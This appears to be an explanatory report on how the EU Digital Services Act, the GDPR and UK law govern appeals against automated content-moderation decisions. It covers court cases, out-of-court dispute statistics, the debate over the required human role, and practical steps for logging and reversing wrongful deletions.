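X, formerly Twitter, failed to give such notice in 2023. Danny Mekić, a Dutch user, had posted about a proposed EU law on child abuse material, and X's software wrongly linked the post to child sexual exploitation. As the European Audiovisual Observatory recounts, he learned from other users that his account no longer appeared in search suggestions, and X at first told him only that its automated systems might have restricted the account. It gave the real reason in January 2024, after an internal review had cleared him. According to DSA Observatory's *The DSA’s first shadow banning case*, Mekić sued under Articles 12 and 17 without a lawyer,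 and his claims included $1.87 in compensation for the paid service he had not received. The Amsterdam District Court ruled in his favour in July 2024.

Once the author of the match comment has the statement, Article 20 gives him at least six months to complain, electronically and free of charge. He need not cite any law. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up, a kind of appeal that many platforms did not previously handle. If the complaint gives sufficient grounds, the platform must restore the comment without undue delay. Either way, it must give the author a reasoned decision. Under Article 20(6), suitably qualified staff must supervise these decisions, and platforms must take them "not solely on the basis of automated means".

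Companies with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million do not have to offer this complaint procedure, but they must still send statements of reasons. Even a small forum with one volunteer moderator should therefore be able to explain a deletion.

### After the platform says no

If the platform rejects the complaint, the author can turn to an independent body certified under Article 21. The author can also use this body without complaining to the platform first, or go to court at any stage. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and up to 180 for very complex disputes. It charges users little or nothing, and if the platform loses, it pays the body's fees. The decision does not bind either side.

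One of these bodies is Appeals Centre Europe, which handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026. The centre overturned the platform's decision in 52% of disputes where it could examine the removed post, according to Courthouse News. In one case, Facebook had removed a Czech photographer's artistic nude although he had blurred the nipples, as Meta's policy required. The centre recommended restoring the photo with an age restriction, and Meta reinstated it.

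Disputes over suspended accounts went much worse. More than 14,000 users asked the centre to review a ban or restriction, and over 5,000 of these disputes were eligible. The centre asks the platform for the last piece of content that led to a moderation decision, as it explains in Tech Policy Press' *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant Is Waking Up*. Platforms supplied this content so rarely that the centre decided fewer than 150 suspension disputes on the evidence. It issued more than 7,000 default decisions instead.

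A default decision shows that the platform produced no evidence, not that the ban was wrong. Headline figures sometimes combine default decisions with rulings that the platform was wrong. In an earlier batch of 1,500 rulings, the centre overturned more than three-quarters of the platforms' decisions, but the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute* notes that these included cases in which the platform had not provided the content.

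Finally, the platform counts the deletion in the report that Article 15 requires at least once a year. It must publish the number of complaints, the median time to decide them and the number of decisions it reversed. It must also describe its automated tools and any safeguards, and give "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Article 15 does not say which errors to count. The example platform could report the 0.2% of automatic deletions that it reverses on appeal, but an honest report would give the 2% from its random audit, with the margin of error and separate figures for each large language.

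### What "not solely" requires

Article 20(6) could mean that a person has to read every complaint, or that people supervise a system in which software settles most complaints. Two legal scholars, Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman, defend the second reading in Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024).

They argue that the law could have explicitly required staff to decide each complaint, whereas "supervision" suggests a more distant role. They find support in Recital 58, which calls for complaint-handling systems that "are subject to human review where automated means are used". Grammatically, "subject to human review" describes the systems rather than the individual complaints.

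The grammatical point is correct, but a recital only helps to interpret a law and cannot remove a duty from its articles. The second half of Article 20(6) forbids platforms from taking the decisions they send to complainants solely by automated means. If software rejects the complaint about the match comment and staff check one rejection in ten, then nine authors in ten have received a decision that no person had any part in. The drafters were more permissive in Article 16, on reports of illegal content, which accepts automated decisions as long as the platform discloses them. The wording of Article 20(6) therefore seems to favour some human part in each complaint, though perhaps a smaller one than reading it from scratch.

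Griffin and Stallman's practical arguments are better. YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in three months. Griffin and Stallman cite law professor Evelyn Douek's view that even the appealed fraction of such decisions would overwhelm any realistic workforce. Platforms would respond by hiring badly paid people to glance at each case, and overworked reviewers tend to confirm the software's recommendation.

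More recent figures suggest the workload is more manageable. Users have challenged 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Over two years, that is about 226,000 complaints a day across all platforms. Reading them at ten minutes each would take about 4,700 people every working day. Griffin and Stallman put Facebook's moderators alone at 15,000 worldwide. Following the strict reading would be expensive, particularly if more people complained once they expected a human answer, but it does not look impossible.

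The argument about effectiveness depends on whom the complaint is meant to help. Griffin and Stallman want a smaller, better-paid group of experts to study representative samples, find out why the software fails and correct it. On the example platform, 130 people appeal each day, 12 of them against a wrong deletion. Suppose software handles the appeals and wrongly upholds half of those 12 deletions, and experts check a random tenth of its decisions. In a month they would find about 18 of the 180 wrongly rejected appeals. That is enough to notice that many involve quoted slurs, and correcting the software would help future authors. The other 162 authors would get nothing unless the platform reopened their cases. Having people read all 130 appeals takes three reviewers, so a platform of this size has little reason to choose between human review of every appeal and expert study of samples.

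Even Griffin and Stallman make an exception for bans. They argue that someone who loses an account completely should usually be able to talk to a person, except in cases such as spam and duplicate accounts. They also want staff to be able to see what triggered the software and to correct its training data after it causes a wrongful ban.

A platform can satisfy both readings if software sorts complaints, collects the thread and groups identical cases, and a qualified person decides each case or group. The platform can also use the expert samples to audit both the software and the reviewers.

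### The right to answer

In October 2025, the European Commission published preliminary findings that the appeals on Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users add explanations or evidence, EUbusiness reports. If an author can't explain that he was quoting someone else, the reviewer has to notice it from the same words that misled the classifier. A Commission official also said that people whose Facebook page had been blocked found it very difficult to appeal, according to heise online's *EU Commission Accuses Meta of Insufficient Complaint Reporting Systems*. The findings were provisional and Meta could respond to them, but a final finding can bring a fine of up to 6% of global revenue, according to the law firm RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026).

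German courts have imposed a similar requirement through contract law. In March 2026, Munich's Higher Regional Court ordered a social network to restore three posts from 2021 and 2022 and reopen the user's account. In *Mangels Anhörung unwirksame Löschung von Beiträgen in sozialen Netzwerken* (2026), the court accepted that a network may set stricter rules than the law does and delete posts that break them. But the network's terms must promise to notify the user promptly after deleting a post and before blocking an account, give the reason, let the user respond and then decide again. The network's 2018 terms promised none of this, so its clauses on deletion and blocking were void.

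The network could not justify the deletions by arguing that the posts had broken its rules. It could have removed criminal content without these clauses, but the court saw no sign of any in the posts it restored. The court rejected several of the author's other claims and made him pay 64% of the costs. It also left open whether the older German case law or Article 20 of the DSA now sets the standard, because the terms met neither. This part of its reasoning does not depend on the human role under Article 20(6).

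Other German courts have also intervened. LHR's *OLG Frankfurt Meta must unblock influencers Instagram account* mentions the Frankfurt order and a July 2026 order from Düsseldorf against Google over a blocked YouTube video. LHR is the law firm that obtained the Düsseldorf order, so its list is probably not a balanced sample.

### When data protection law also applies

The DSA permits automatic deletion, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also applies. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards.

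A permanent ban on someone who earns a living through the account could well be significant enough for Article 22 to apply. Deleting one comment about a goalkeeper probably isn't, though arguably every removal has a legal effect because it enforces a contract. Measures between these two can also count. Pinsent Masons reports that in a second case brought by Mekić, a Dutch court relied partly on Article 22 when it ordered X to explain how its software had come to restrict his account.

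The contract exception is also easier to defend for deletions than for bans. A platform with a million posts a day can plausibly argue it could not run the service without automatic deletion. But if it bans 50 people a day, it could have someone review each case.

A decision can fall under Article 22 even when a person reviews it. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same logic, a moderation score could count as the decision if reviewers almost always follow it. A platform that relies on human review to stay outside Article 22 should be able to show how often its reviewers overrule the model.

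The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, addressed the overlap in its draft *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025). The Board suggests that platforms searching for illegal content on their own initiative should avoid automated decisions with legal effects, according to Digital Watch's *EDPB issues guidelines on GDPR-DSA tension for platforms* (2025). The Board also asks for human oversight when platforms handle reports, according to Morais Leitão's *EDPB issues Guidelines on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025). The digital-rights network EDRi (2025) welcomed the Board's warnings about the error rates of machine-learning moderation. A strict reading of the draft would leave less room for automatic deletion than the DSA does.

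In November 2025 the European Commission proposed redrafting Article 22 of the GDPR to state more clearly when solely automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would not change Article 20(6) of the DSA, so platforms would still have to involve people in deciding complaints.

### The United Kingdom

In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the country's version of Article 22 with looser rules, in force since February 2026. They allow most significant automated decisions if the person is told, can respond and can get a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as political opinions or religion, and posts often reveal these.

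The UK's Online Safety Act has no equivalent of Article 20(6). A service meets its duties under the Act if it follows the corresponding codes of practice published by the regulator, Ofcom. The codes on illegal content, in force since March 2025, generally leave services free to choose how they combine software and moderators. In a few areas, such as comparing images with fingerprints of known child abuse material, the codes recommend automated detection, with people checking a suitable proportion of the matches. This is close to the supervision that Griffin and Stallman have in mind.

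The codes expect large or riskier services to set targets for how quickly and accurately they decide appeals. When an appeal succeeds, the service should reverse its action and, where it can, stop its software from taking the same content down again. In June 2025 Ofcom proposed wider use of automated detection, including for material not previously identified. Detecting new material produces more mistakes than matching known images, so people would have to check a larger proportion of what the software flags.

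### What to log and who may reverse a decision

A platform cannot reconsider a deletion it can no longer reconstruct. For each one, it should keep:

- the post and the surrounding thread as they stood at the time
- the score, the threshold, and the versions of the model and the rule
- whether a person looked before the deletion, and what that person decided
- the statement of reasons, any complaint, and the name and reasons of whoever decided it.

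Complaints can arrive six months after a deletion, and an outside body can take another six months to decide, so a year is a reasonable minimum for keeping deleted posts. When a platform suspends an account, it should also keep the posts that led to the suspension. Without them, it will lose by default at bodies such as Appeals Centre Europe, even when the ban was right.

The person who decides a complaint should not have taken part in the original decision, and needs the authority to reverse it without asking the team whose performance figures would suffer. The European Commission reports that platforms made 99% of their decisions in the first half of 2025 under their own terms and conditions, so reviewers mostly need to know the platform's rules and the language of the post. Lawyers can handle the few cases that depend on national law.

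A reversal has to undo everything that followed from the mistake, including strikes and lost reach. It should also protect the post from being deleted again. The Munich court forbade the network to delete five of the author's posts if he published them again in the same context, and set a penalty of up to €250,000 for violations. A platform can store a fingerprint of each restored text and send later copies to a reviewer instead of deleting them automatically. It shouldn't approve the copies automatically either, because someone could direct the same words at a new target.

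Organised groups may flood the appeals queue. Article 23 of the DSA lets a platform suspend processing complaints from people who often submit manifestly unfounded ones, but only after warning them and assessing each case. Under Recital 63, a complaint is manifestly unfounded only if it is obvious to a layperson, without any real analysis, that it has no basis, so losing several appeals is not enough to justify a suspension.

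### Whether the post stays down in the meantime

The DSA doesn't require a platform to restore a post while it considers a complaint. The platform can use the earlier rule for holding posts to decide whether to restore it. With the values used there, a post should stay hidden if the chance that it breaks the rules is above 20%. The last three percentages in the table are assumptions.

| Complaint about | Chance of a violation | While a person decides |
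|---|---|---|
| An ordinary automatic deletion | 91% | Keep it hidden |
| A deletion that a language model, given the thread, now doubts | 15% | Restore it |
| A reported post that the platform left up | 10% | Leave it up |
| A deletion under a rule now known to be faulty | 2% | Restore it |

The first figure comes from the example platform, where 118 of 130 daily appeals concern posts that did break the rules. The second row describes what is probably the best use of a language model in an appeals process. The model can restore the match comment within seconds, and because a person still makes the final decision, this should be compatible with Article 20(6).

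In Germany, the terms also need to mention temporary removal. The Munich court found that the network's 2018 terms gave it no right to hide a post even while checking it, and that hiding the post was a breach although the network later restored it. A network should hear from the user before it blocks an account.

### After a faulty mass removal

Suppose a badly written word rule deletes 30,000 permitted posts in an afternoon, and one author in ten appeals. Three reviewers, spending ten minutes on each appeal, can decide 144 a day, but existing appeals already take up 130 of those. At the remaining 14 a day, the 3,000 extra appeals would take seven months. Moving all 20 reviewers from the ordinary queue to appeals would cut that to a little more than three days, but the other 27,000 posts would stay down because their authors had not appealed.

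The platform should treat this as one mistake. Someone senior switches the rule off, pulls every deletion it caused from the log and reads a random sample of perhaps 100. By the earlier figures, the platform should restore the whole group if fewer than two-thirds of the posts break the rules, and after an error like this the share will be far lower. Before restoring them, it can run the posts through the ordinary classifier and leave deleted any that score 0.99 or more, which it would have deleted anyway. It then lifts the strikes, writes to all the authors, and closes the complaints about restored posts with a reasoned decision that a qualified person has approved.

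The reviewers can then read the remaining complaints, starting with those about suspended accounts and posts on ongoing events. If these still exceed 14 a day, the platform should borrow people from the ordinary review queue and raise the bottom of the review band until they return.
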